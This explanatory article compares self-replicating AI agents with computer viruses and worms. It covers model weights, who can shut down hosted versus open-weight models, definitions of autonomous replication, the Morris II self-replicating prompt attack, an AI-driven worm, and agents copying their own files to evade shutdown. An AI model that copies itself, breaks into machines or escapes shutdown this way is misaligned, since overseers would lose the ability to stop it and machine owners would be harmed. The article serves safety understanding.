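# Self-replicating AI and computer viruses: why such systems are hard to switch off

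## Viruses, worms and language models: the terms needed

Self-replicating AI is AI software that can set up working copies of itself on computers without human help. Researchers care about it largely because copying could weaken a simple safety measure, which is switching off a system that misbehaves. A single program on one machine is easy to switch off. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies could turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

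People who doubt that AI could be switched off often point to computer viruses. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is typical. It lists five famous outbreaks, from the Morris Worm of 1988 to WannaCry, in which unplugging machines did little because the software was already multiplying elsewhere. The post adds that AI models are "also just files", which can be stored in countless places. The strength of this argument depends on what sort of file a model is, whose machines it runs on, and what the word "virus" covers, which is less than most people suppose.

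### Viruses, worms and botnets

In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote a small self-reproducing program and demonstrated it to a security seminar. Spafford (1994) recounts in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* that Cohen's adviser, Len Adleman, suggested calling it a computer virus. The analogy was to a biological virus, a small shell of genetic material that injects its contents into a much larger cell and makes that cell produce more viruses.

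In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". The infected program, called the host, usually still works, but whenever someone runs it, the virus also runs with that person's permissions and can infect more programs. In Cohen's example, a virus infects a program belonging to user A. When user B runs that program, the virus can spread to B's files too. Given time, it can reach everyone connected to A through a chain of sharing, including people who have never exchanged anything with A directly.

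The definition doesn't require harm. Cohen imagined a virus that asks the user's permission and then compresses the program it attaches itself to, which saves disk space. It would still be a virus, because it infects other programs. Any damage a virus does comes from a separate part called the payload, which some viruses lack. Cohen also proved that no general method can detect every virus. Viruses of that period were typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long, according to Spafford, and 4,000 bytes is a page or two of plain text.

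A worm is a complete program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. It needs no host program and leaves other programs unchanged. According to *Worm*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, it also needs no user to start its spread. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, took the name from the "tapeworms" in a 1975 science fiction novel. They used it for programs, described in 1982, that moved between workstations doing chores such as delivering mail.

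Cohen called it a common misconception to count programs that simply propagate through networks as viruses, since they infect nothing. But Spafford objects that Cohen's formal definition covers anything that can reproduce, including worms and even ordinary file-transfer programs. The press has never distinguished viruses from worms, and neither does the forum post. Four of the post's five "computer viruses" are usually classified as worms. Most writers also call the fifth, ILOVEYOU, a worm, although it spread when people opened an email attachment.

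An AI system that copied itself would usually be closer to a worm than to a virus, because it would place its files on another machine and run them there as a separate program. It would have no reason to insert itself into an existing program, and a large model's files are far larger than almost any program they could attach to. The nearest AI counterpart to a virus is probably a piece of text that leads an AI system to repeat it in its own messages, where other AI systems then read it. Like a virus, this text depends on a host, which here is the AI system that reads it.

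A "botnet", from "robot" and "network", is a set of compromised computers that obey one operator. The term refers to who commands the machines, whereas "virus" and "worm" refer to how code spreads. *Botnet*, an entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes criminals who breach the security of several users' computers and organise them into a network they can manage remotely. The owners may not notice because, as IEEE's *Botnet* explains, each device goes on working normally for its owner while it also carries out the operator's commands. Worms and other kinds of malicious software can build botnets, but a worm that takes no orders from anyone does not.

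### What a language model is on a disk

Most of the AI systems at issue have a large language model at their core, which is a model that takes in text and produces text. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the underlying structure, a neural network, as layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, and that strength is a number called a weight. During training, software adjusts the weights again and again so that the model makes fewer mistakes on a vast stock of examples. When training ends, the developer saves the numbers in files. Those files are the model, in the sense in which someone can copy or delete a model. (The word "parameters" covers the weights and a few other numbers learned in the same way, and people use the two terms almost interchangeably.)

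The size of the files is easy to estimate:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen3.5-397B, for example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters. For a version that uses 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the formula gives 397 gigabytes. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the actual size as 378.3 gibibytes, or about 406 gigabytes. This is slightly more than the calculated size, probably because such files keep some of their numbers at higher precision. The model is roughly a hundred million times the size of the largest virus in Spafford's range.

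Models vary widely in size, though. Qwen3.8-27B, in the same table, takes up about 31 gigabytes. Developers can also shrink a model by storing each number with fewer bits, which usually makes the model less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, almost three quarters as many as the large Qwen model, but it stores some of them in 4 bits each and takes up about 160 gigabytes.

A file of weights does nothing on its own. Spafford notes that a virus cannot spread by infecting pure data, because a computer does not execute pure data. Cohen points out that whether information counts as data or as a program depends on what interprets it. Weights are data until other software loads them and calculates with them. Running a trained model in this way to produce output is called inference. The software feeds in the text so far, the model computes which fragment of a word should come next,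 the software adds that fragment to the text, and the cycle repeats. An answer of a few hundred words takes hundreds of cycles.

Each cycle involves arithmetic on billions of numbers. An ordinary processor can do this, but it is very slow for a large model. Operators therefore use chips that perform many calculations at once, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). To run at full speed, these chips need the model's weights in their own fast memory. The standard version of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, enough for Qwen3.8-27B. The larger model's 406 gigabytes of weights need at least six H100s, and the text in progress also takes up memory.

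Some designs reduce the arithmetic. The large Qwen model uses only about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each fragment of text, but the selection changes from one fragment to the next, so the operator normally keeps all of them loaded in memory. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues note that "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more computing power to run.

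A copy of a model can sit inactive on a disk, where it costs almost nothing to keep, or it can run, which takes expensive chips and power. Cutting the power ends inference at once but leaves the file on the disk, where someone can load it again. Deleting the file does not by itself stop a copy that is already in memory.

### Agents and scaffolds

A model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line (a window for controlling a computer by typing instructions), and run it in a loop toward a goal. Each time through the loop, the model produces text that specifies an action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new text, which the model uses to produce the next action. Bengio and colleagues list Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent as examples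 of agents.

The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the tools and the instructions. Because the model's weights do not change while the agent works, the scaffold also supplies a memory, which may be just a file of notes. A scaffold is a conventional program and can be very small compared with the model.

An agent's scaffold and model can run on different machines. In many agents, the scaffold runs on a user's laptop or a rented server and, at every step, sends a request over the internet to a model in a company's data centre. The user can halt such an agent by closing the scaffold, and the company can halt it by refusing the scaffold's requests. When the scaffold and the weights are on the same machine, whoever controls that machine controls both.

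### Who can stop a model

A hosted model runs only on machines that its provider controls. Users reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API). An API is an agreed format for sending requests from one program to another, so users' own software can use the model. Users receive the model's output but not its weights. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 are offered to the public as hosted models.

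The provider can stop a hosted model by closing a customer's account, withdrawing the model from everybody or shutting down the servers. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer that controls deployment can restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. A popular model runs as many copies at once, often in several data centres. Where the provider rents these from a cloud company, that company can cut them off too. All this assumes that nobody else has obtained the weights. Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025.

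An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Many people call such models "open source", but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reserves that term for models whose developers also share the training data and code. The difference hardly affects how difficult a model is to stop, because the weights are enough to run it. A developer that also offers the model as an online service can shut down that service, but not the copies other people have downloaded.

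Tse and colleagues describe open release as one-directional, since a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release. Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, can remove the files, which makes them harder to find, but copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain. Download counts give an idea of how many copies there may be. *The ATOM Report* (2026) puts them at 152.4 million for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and at 68.3 million for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These counts don't measure how many copies are running, because one company's servers may fetch the same file thousands of times, and many people download a model and never start it.

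Whoever operates a machine running a copy of an open-weight model can stop that copy. A hobbyist can close the program, and a firm that rents out servers can end a customer's session. But no one, including the developer, has authority over all the copies at once.

A copy may also run on a machine whose owner does not know about it, as in a botnet. The weights might come from an open release or from a theft. The owner could easily stop the copy by ending the program or unplugging the machine, but has no reason to try. Whoever put the copy there, a person or conceivably another AI system, knows where it is but may want to leave it running. The model's developer may not know that the copy exists, and would have no access to the machine even if it did.

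## What counts as an AI system copying itself

AI systems can reach new machines in several ways, and people call nearly all of them self-replication. The word covers at least four different events:

- A person or a program copies a model's weights to another disk.
- An agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, and the copy can act and make further copies.
- A hosted model, which has no access to its own weights, installs an open-weight model to carry on its task.
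- Text moves between AI systems while the models stay where they are. It may be a message that leads each model to repeat it, or the small files that hold an agent's instructions and memory.

These events leave different things running in different places, which affects who could stop them.

### Copied weights and working copies

Copying a model's weights takes no intelligence. Any file-transfer program can do it, and every download of an open-weight model is an example. One more copy of an open-weight model changes little, but a copy of a hosted model's weights outside the company means the provider is no longer the only one who can run the model.

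A working copy needs the model's weights, software to run them, a scaffold and instructions, and a machine with enough memory and processing power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counted a replication as successful once the newly installed model answered requests. Its stricter test, for "chain replication", required the copy itself to start an agent that goes on to make the next copy. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a similar task called recursive replication. Copies that can replicate are harder to shut down than copies that only answer requests, because they may have made more copies before anyone finds them.

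The weights don't have to come from the original system. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of sending the file it already had. Both files contain the same numbers, so the result is the same model.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) gives a stricter definition, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep in a later edition of the same title. An agent replicates itself if it deploys "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software the code needs to run. Copying only the weights doesn't count, because the weights alone aren't functional. Installing a different model or moving only the agent's text files doesn't count either. The definition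 doesn't cover how long the replica could keep running.

### What autonomous replication and adaptation adds

A copy on a rented server runs only until the money runs out. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore looked at what a system would need in order to last. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called this "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things on its own:

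- earn money, whether by freelance work or by crime
- turn money or other resources into computing power
- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when an approach is failing and switch to another

Copying covers only part of this list. A system also needs money to pay for the chips that each copy runs on, and it must be able to change its approach when, for example, a hosting company closes its account. A system could copy itself perfectly in a laboratory, on machines that researchers set up for it, and still be unable to get money or change its approach.

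A system can meet the definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) even if it could never get its weights out of its developer's data centre. Kinniment and colleagues defined ARA this way so that the threshold would cover cases in which someone leaks or steals the weights. Their tests didn't involve the agents' own weights either, since the agents used GPT-4 and Claude, which are hosted models. One of the twelve tasks was to set up GPT-J, a small open-weight model, on a rented server, and another was to write a new agent that used OpenAI's API. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

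Other organisations have kept the name ARA but changed its meaning. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds resisting shutdown and acting illegally in ways that amount to severe harm. Anthropic's definition, as quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), covers gathering resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". It doesn't mention copying. If a system could run unattended for months but anyone could switch it off, it might meet Anthropic's definition but would fail OpenAI's.

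The phrase "autonomous replication" often means something close to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses it to include earning money and adapting to obstacles. The AI Security Institute divides the ability into obtaining weights, deploying them on new machines, obtaining resources, and persistence, which includes staying out of human control, and tests each part separately. A model that fails some of the tests probably can't replicate in the outside world, but the institute doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could.

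### A hosted model that installs another model

Air and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Because these models couldn't transfer their own weights, the researchers put the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the agent's machine and had the agent install Qwen, with a scaffold, on another machine. Claude installed Qwen successfully in 81% of attempts, the highest success rate in the study. The researchers ran these tests to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they become as capable as the best hosted ones.

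Whether Claude copied itself depends on what "itself" means. Under both ARA and the Shanghai definition, it means the weights, so Claude only installed some software, as it does for programmers every day. If it means the task, something was copied, because the new machine now has instructions and a model that can follow them.

Shutting the system down probably means stopping its task. If Anthropic withdrew Claude from every customer, the installed Qwen would keep running and would still have the task. But Qwen was much less reliable than Claude at making the next copy.

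### Morris II and self-replicating prompts

Text can spread like a worm without anyone copying a model. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, demonstrated this with a program they called Morris II, after the Morris Worm of 1988. (This is Stav Cohen, not the Fred Cohen who defined the computer virus.)

Their main target was an email assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant stores incoming messages in a database. When it drafts an email, it looks up messages that seem relevant and passes them to the model. An attacker sends a message containing text that leads the model to repeat that text in its draft and to do some harm, such as revealing private details from other emails. The assistant stores the message and later retrieves it for a draft. The model repeats the text, the user sends the email, and the recipient's assistant stores it in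 turn.

Cohen and colleagues give a formal definition. In slightly simplified notation, a text x replicates in a model G if

G(w + x + y) = p + x

where w and y are ordinary text around x, the plus sign joins pieces of text, and p is the harmful output. Since x comes out again, it can be part of the next model's input. An ordinary prompt leads a model to produce data, but a self-replicating prompt leads it to produce another prompt. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

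All of this took place in a laboratory. Cohen and colleagues first used an email application they had written, running on their own laptops. In a revised version, they used a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, and the worm compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails the model generated. A conference version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that each compromised assistant reached 20 others within one to three days. These figures apply to the simulated email network, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that they show the attack is feasible but do not show an outbreak on public email systems. The attack also needs an application that automatically stores and reuses messages from strangers.

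The worm's text has to come out of the model much as it went in, so software can look for the repetition. The revised version of the paper describes a filter that compares the model's input with its output. In tests, the filter caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes attacks like Morris II from agents that copy themselves. In Morris II, the language model is mainly the worm's target or the environment it spreads in, whereas an AI-driven worm uses the model to work out how to reach the next machine.

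### Personality self-replicators

Copying text may also be enough to copy an agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, lets users give an agent lasting goals and a personality. According to Liu and colleagues, a "SOUL" file holds the agent's core instructions. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, far less than a millionth of the size of a large model's weights. Anyone can download the rest of the program, which usually connects to the model over the internet. An agent can therefore copy itself by copying its files to another server and starting OpenClaw there. Agents that spread this way are called "personality self-replicators".

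This would often be harmless. A user might ask her agent to set up a second copy on a server she rents, and she could stop both. The worry is copies that nobody supervises. Moving 50 kilobytes is so easy that agents could spread this way long before they could steal a large model's weights. They would need money to pay for servers and use of the model, and they might earn it or get it through scams. Their files would also change over time, and agents whose changes helped them spread would become more common, even if nobody intended it. People who make this argument generally expect damage on the scale of computer viruses, not a catastrophe.

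Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents read posts on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and found some evidence that the files do change. Agents using MiniMax-M2.1, a Chinese open-weight model, often rewrote their SOUL files, while agents using less capable models left theirs unchanged.

The same experiments cast doubt on the idea that an agent is just its files, because agents with the same "personality" behaved differently depending on the model they used. Liu and colleagues gave one of the rewritten SOUL files to agents using four different models and tried to trick each agent with 30 malicious web pages. The agent using MiniMax-M2.1 fell for none of them, but two agents using Qwen models each fell for a third of them.

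An agent whose copies use a hosted model depends on the model's provider, which can refuse the copies' requests if it can distinguish them from other users' requests. The agent could switch to an open-weight model on a machine that the provider doesn't control. It would then be harder to stop, but it might also be less capable or behave differently.

### Hard cases

If an employee puts a hosted model's weights on a public website, the model hasn't replicated itself, because a person spread the weights. It would be autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) if someone later ran the leaked model as an agent that paid for its own servers and made more copies, regardless of how the first copy got out.

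An agent that runs a prepared copying script is harder to classify. Someone else has written a program that installs the weights, the scaffold and the supporting software on a second machine, and the agent only has to start it. The result is a complete working copy, and nobody helped at the time, so the Shanghai definition seems to count it. Yet if a timer had started the same script, few people would say that the AI system had copied itself. When something goes wrong, such as a full disk, the script stops with an error message, whereas a capable agent may find a way round the problem. ARA includes this ability, but the Shanghai definition does not. Switching off the new copy takes the same work whichever way it was made.

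Cloud services copy models all the time. When demand rises, ordinary management software loads the weights, code and runtime environment onto more machines and starts more instances, without needing a person to approve each one. No AI agent chooses to make these copies, and the operator can shut down the whole service however many instances it has.

Liu and colleagues put agents in charge of this process. They told the agents to keep a service available on a group of machines while an automated process kept removing instances. An agent reached the "replication" milestone if it launched at least one new instance, even inside the existing service. To complete the task, it had to create a new, separate service. Mistral-small-3.1, an open-weight model, launched new instances in every run but never created a separate service. Adding instances is routine administration, and even a separate service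 still ran on machines the operator controlled. Some agents used hosted models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Their new instances can't have contained those models' weights, so the experiment measured something looser than the Shanghai definition.

A model may also install a rival model for ordinary reasons. If a programmer asks Claude to set up Qwen on an office server, the server ends up running the same software as in Air and colleagues' tests. But Qwen has no instructions to continue Claude's work, so it is just a new installation. If Claude had handed its task to Qwen, stopping the task would mean stopping Qwen as well.

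The table shows what someone would have to stop in each case. It assumes the people in the last column know about the copies, which may not be true.

| What spreads | What someone would have to stop | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| A weights file | Nothing is running yet, but every stored file could be loaded later | Whoever controls each disk; a website can remove only its own download |
| A working copy of an agent | Every running copy, and every stored file that could restart one | The operator of each machine, or the company that rents it out; the developer only on its own machines |
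| An open-weight model that a hosted model has installed | The installed model, and the hosted model's agent if it could install more | The machine's operator or hosting company for the installed model; the provider for the hosted one |
| A self-replicating prompt | The repetition of the text, and the stored messages that contain it | The companies that run the assistants, by filtering and deleting messages; each user, by turning the assistant off |
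| An agent's text files, used with a hosted model | The scaffold on each server, or its access to the model | The server's operator or hosting company; the model's provider, until the agent switches to another model |

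## Where the comparison with viruses and worms holds and where it fails

In August, Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that "self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here". He meant the program in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built as an experiment. It breaks into computers and uses their GPUs to run the language model that directs it. Strictly speaking, it is a worm, but the word "virus" suggests a disease that spreads from host to host faster than anyone can treat it. Whether an AI system could spread like that depends on what it needs to copy itself, and theories of self-copying machines existed before computer viruses did.

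### A description that is both copied and carried out

In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures on how a machine could build another machine like itself. They appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He began with the puzzle that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations more complicated ones, while machines seem able to make only simpler machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes because it has to contain a description of the product and rules for putting it together.

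Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among loose parts. It has three units:

- a constructor, A, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts
- a copier, B, which duplicates descriptions
- a control unit, C, which starts the other two at the right times, attaches a description to the new machine and sets it loose

Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The control unit has B duplicate φ(X), then has A build X, which uses up one of the duplicates. It attaches another duplicate to the result, giving X + φ(X). Nothing in these steps depends on what X is, so X can be the machine itself:

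(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

None of the three units can reproduce alone. Together they can, because the machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. If the machine had only a constructor, the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, without end. Similarly, in cells, some enzymes copy the DNA, while other parts of the cell read it to make proteins.

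| Role | Biological virus | Computer worm | AI agent that copies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Its genes | Its program code | Weights, scaffold and instructions |
| What copies the description | Enzymes, some from the cell and some that the virus's genes specify | The computer's file and network software | The same file and network software |
| What carries it out | The cell's machinery for making proteins | The processor and operating system | The processor or GPU, with inference software |
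| What controls the process | The virus's genes, together with the cell | The worm's code | The model's output, which the scaffold turns into actions |

Viruses, worms and self-replicating AI agents all consist mostly of a description of themselves and rely on their surroundings for the other parts of von Neumann's self-replicating machine. Replication is easiest for a worm, because any suitable computer can already run its code, whereas an AI agent may have to install inference software first.

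Von Neumann warned that assembling a machine from parts that are already nearly complete organisms explains little about reproduction. The same caution applies to AI experiments. The Toronto worm's agent often made mistakes when it installed copies, so the researchers wrote tools to handle the routine steps and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. This is still self-replication by most definitions, but it succeeded partly because of the researchers' tools.

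### Spafford on viruses and life

Biologists disagree about whether biological viruses are alive. Spafford asked the same question about computer viruses, using a list of nine properties that two other researchers had associated with life.

Computer viruses have several properties of living things. A virus is a pattern rather than a particular physical object, and it carries a stored representation of itself, as an organism does in its DNA. It reacts to its surroundings and changes them. It usually stops working if someone removes a piece. Many viruses could cope with disk errors or a shortage of storage. Reports from the period suggested that the number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year. Viruses also had something like habitats, since one written for a certain type of computer couldn't survive on another. One virus, DenZuk, searched for copies of another virus, Brain, and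 overwrote them.

Spafford concluded that computer viruses aren't alive. One reason was that the computer does the copying, not the virus. He argued that if code counted as self-reproducing because a computer follows it, so would the blueprints for a Xerox machine, since somebody could build the machine and use it to photocopy the blueprints. He also denied that viruses have a metabolism. They run on the computer's electricity, but the computer would use just as much running a game. His last reason was that viruses didn't evolve, because programmers had made every change, including the ones that looked like camouflage or territorial behaviour.

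The blueprint argument applies equally to biological viruses, since a flu virus copies nothing outside a cell. It also applies to a file of model weights on a disk. A running AI agent is less like a blueprint. The computer still moves the files, but the model's output determines where they go, what else the new machine needs and what to try when a step fails.

The point about electricity is out of date. A modern GPU draws several times as much power running a model as it does idle, so an unwanted copy costs the owner money and the extra power use shows on the meter.

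Spafford thought that someone could write a virus capable of evolving. But he expected it to be "many orders of magnitude larger than most host programs", and probably larger than the operating system, so there might not be enough machines able to run it. A language model has the same size problem, though it isn't the evolving virus he had in mind.

### Slammer and a small language model

The Slammer worm of January 2003, also called Sapphire, shows how fast a very small program can spread. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) gave its size as 376 bytes, about as many characters as three or four ordinary sentences. With the addressing information a network needs, it fitted into one 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could attack another and deliver the worm in a single message, without waiting for an answer. At first the number of infected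 machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes Slammer had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all.

A language model with 9 billion parameters is small by current standards. At 4 bits per parameter, its size compares with Slammer's as follows:

9,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4,500,000,000 bytes, or 4.5 gigabytes

4,500,000,000 ÷ 376 ≈ 12,000,000

So the model is about twelve million times as large. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, which was fast for a server in 2003, sending a Slammer packet takes about 32 millionths of a second and sending the model takes six minutes. In the ten minutes Slammer needed to cover the internet, one such server couldn't have finished sending a second copy of the model. Putting the model on 75,000 machines would require moving about 340 terabytes of data. The packets that infected the same number of machines with Slammer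 totaled about 30 megabytes.

Connections have become faster since then, and a data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second could carry the 4.5 gigabytes in under four seconds and the 406-gigabyte Qwen model in about five and a half minutes. On such links, sending the files is no longer the main delay. Slammer repeated one short routine very quickly, but an AI agent has to examine each target and run inference at every step. In the longest chain that Air and colleagues ran, three copies in a row took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, even though each agent had a prepared target. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of a small test network.

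A slow worm can still infect many machines. The Code Red worm of 2001 was about ten times the size of Slammer, and the number of machines it had infected doubled only every 37 minutes, yet it reached more than 359,000 machines in a day. That is probably more than Slammer ever infected, because Code Red had more vulnerable machines to infect.

A worm's speed affects whether people have time to react. Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. A worm that takes days to spread gives administrators a chance to notice it, identify it and disconnect machines. The Toronto researchers expect this window to shrink as models and chips get faster.

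Size also makes a copy easier to find. Slammer drew attention because it flooded networks with traffic. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had stopped after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines. A working language model, by contrast, takes up gigabytes of disk and memory and keeps a processor or GPU busy, all of which an administrator can look for. But a household may never look, and a company that runs many AI jobs could mistake the copy for one of its own.

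### What could serve as a host

A biological virus can infect only certain kinds of cell, and the Slammer worm could infect only computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database program or a smaller version of it. An AI agent doesn't depend on one particular program in this way, but it needs a machine that can run its model.

The Toronto worm's model needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers estimated from Nvidia's revenue and typical prices that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs had shipped in four years, most of them with at least that much memory. That figure overstates the number of possible hosts, because one server often holds eight GPUs, and many of the servers belong to companies with full-time security staff.

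A 4.5-gigabyte model could run on far more machines, including many gaming computers, but smaller models are generally less capable. The smallest model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' tests had 27 billion parameters. That limit may not last. In *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, CBS News (2026) reported a warning from Anthropic researchers that small models could clone themselves onto smart televisions and household appliances.

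An agent can also occupy a machine that is too weak to run its model. On such machines, the Toronto worm installed only its scaffold, which sent requests to a model on a captured GPU machine. Satellite viruses are a rough biological parallel, since they can multiply only in cells that another virus has also infected. The worm's scaffold-only copies add to the number of infected machines, but they can do little without access to a model on a GPU machine. To stop the worm's reasoning, defenders would have to find all the GPU machines, which might be a small fraction of the total.

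The comparison with a virus fails here for a hosted model, because copies of the scaffold still depend on the provider. It fits open-weight models much better, and it would also fit a hosted model much better if someone had stolen its weights.

### Identical weights, different behaviour

Biological viruses change because the enzymes that copy their genes make mistakes. Most mistakes are harmful or make no difference, but a few help the virus spread or escape the immune system, and the variants that carry them become more common.

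Copies of a computer worm are normally identical, but some computer viruses disguise each copy differently. Spafford calls these polymorphic, and notes that their structure varies according to a pattern that a programmer devised, while what they do stays the same. Selection happens through people, who write a new version when antivirus software begins to catch a virus.

The weights of an AI system also copy exactly, but its behaviour varies because models usually generate each fragment of text partly at random and every copy has its own notes and surroundings. Two copies of the same agent may try quite different things on the same machine. In the Toronto experiment, one copy sometimes succeeded where another had failed. This variation doesn't require a mutation, and the successful copy doesn't necessarily pass anything on.

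Evolution requires differences that offspring inherit. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, von Neumann wanted to explain this inherited variation, since even a growing crystal copies itself in a trivial sense. He added a fourth unit, D, to the three units that handle his machine's reproduction, A, B and C. D does some other job. A random change in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. If the change is in the description of D, the offspring has a different D but still reproduces normally and passes the difference on.

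An AI agent has parts of both kinds. The software that runs the model and installs new copies is like A, B and C, and a random change there usually breaks it. The agent's goals and notes are more like D, since a copy with altered goals or notes can still work well and pass the changes on. The Toronto worm's agent also sometimes rewrote its own code without being told to. Spafford said in 1994 that computer viruses changed only when programmers changed them, but that is no longer true of every self-copying program.

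It is less clear whether selection would then have much effect. Selection needs many generations, and the longest line of descent in the Toronto experiment had seven. For now, AI developers improve models much faster than selection among copies could, but a running copy gets those improvements only if it replaces its weights with a newer model's.

### Why one patch may not be enough

People who recover from a viral infection, or who are vaccinated against it, are often immune to that virus afterwards. Computers get something similar from a patch, a software update that removes the flaw a worm exploits. Antivirus scanners work more like antibodies, since they search files for patterns from known viruses. Spafford also mentions a form of inoculation. Some viruses marked infected files to avoid infecting them twice, so defenders could put the same mark on clean files to keep the virus from infecting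 them.

These defences rely on the attacker doing the same thing every time. Slammer exploited a single flaw, and Microsoft had released a patch for it about six months earlier. A patched server was safe from Slammer however many infected machines attacked it. Some worms carry several methods of attack, but their programmers choose these in advance, so defenders can identify and block each one.

An AI agent can look for a way into each machine. The Toronto researchers contrast the "encoded logic" of an ordinary worm with the "generated logic" of theirs, which works out an attack after examining the target. It might get into one machine through outdated software and into the next through a password that nobody had changed. Patching the software would still protect a machine against the first attack, but not the second. The agent could also use published reports of new flaws, including some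 disclosed after its model's training ended.

This is the most important difference between an AI-driven worm and earlier worms, but it's easy to exaggerate. An agent can exploit only weaknesses that exist, and the Toronto researchers had planted at least one in every machine. A well-maintained network would offer far fewer openings. Defenders do lose the convenience of stopping an outbreak by fixing one widely publicized flaw, and have to deal with common weaknesses in general.

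Human intruders have always adapted to their targets, but this takes skilled work, so they have tended to save it for targets worth the effort. Worms have reached huge numbers of machines using a fixed method. An AI-driven worm could adapt to each target and still spread that widely.

It also weakens the protection that comes from running a variety of software. An organisation whose computers all run the same software can lose them all to one worm. A worm that exploits a flaw in Windows can't use it against Linux. But the Toronto network contained many versions of both, on servers, workstations and small devices, and the worm still reached more than half of it.

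The AI copies could be vulnerable because they all have the same weights. An input that makes one fail would probably affect many others, and defenders who captured one copy could learn a good deal about the rest.

A scanner could easily recognise an exact copy of a popular open-weight model, but it could not treat every copy as an infection, as it would with a virus. Thousands of people have the same file for ordinary reasons, and finding it on a computer does not show whether a person or an AI put it there. It would be more suspicious if the model were running and nobody responsible for the computer had started it.

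### Rohlf's objections

In October 2024, the security researcher Chris Rohlf argued in *AI Replication* that people worried about self-replicating AI had paid too little attention to how computers work and to the economics of using them. He called the likelihood of autonomous replication "extremely low in the short to medium term" (Rohlf, 2024). Less than two years later, two research teams had agents copying themselves from machine to machine in controlled tests. Some of his objections have held up better than others, so they are worth considering separately.

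Rohlf pointed out that language models need particular GPUs and a lot of memory, which most computers lack. He acknowledged that an agent could use less if it accepted lower precision, and smaller models have become good enough. The open-weight models that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' tests ran on one or two data-centre GPUs. One model with 35 billion parameters never produced a working copy, but its successor of the same size sometimes did. Hardware is still an obstacle. When the Toronto researchers gave their agent administrator access to GPU machines, it got a model running there and launched a copy in 69% of attempts. Launching a copy that could use a model running elsewhere succeeded in 94% of attempts.

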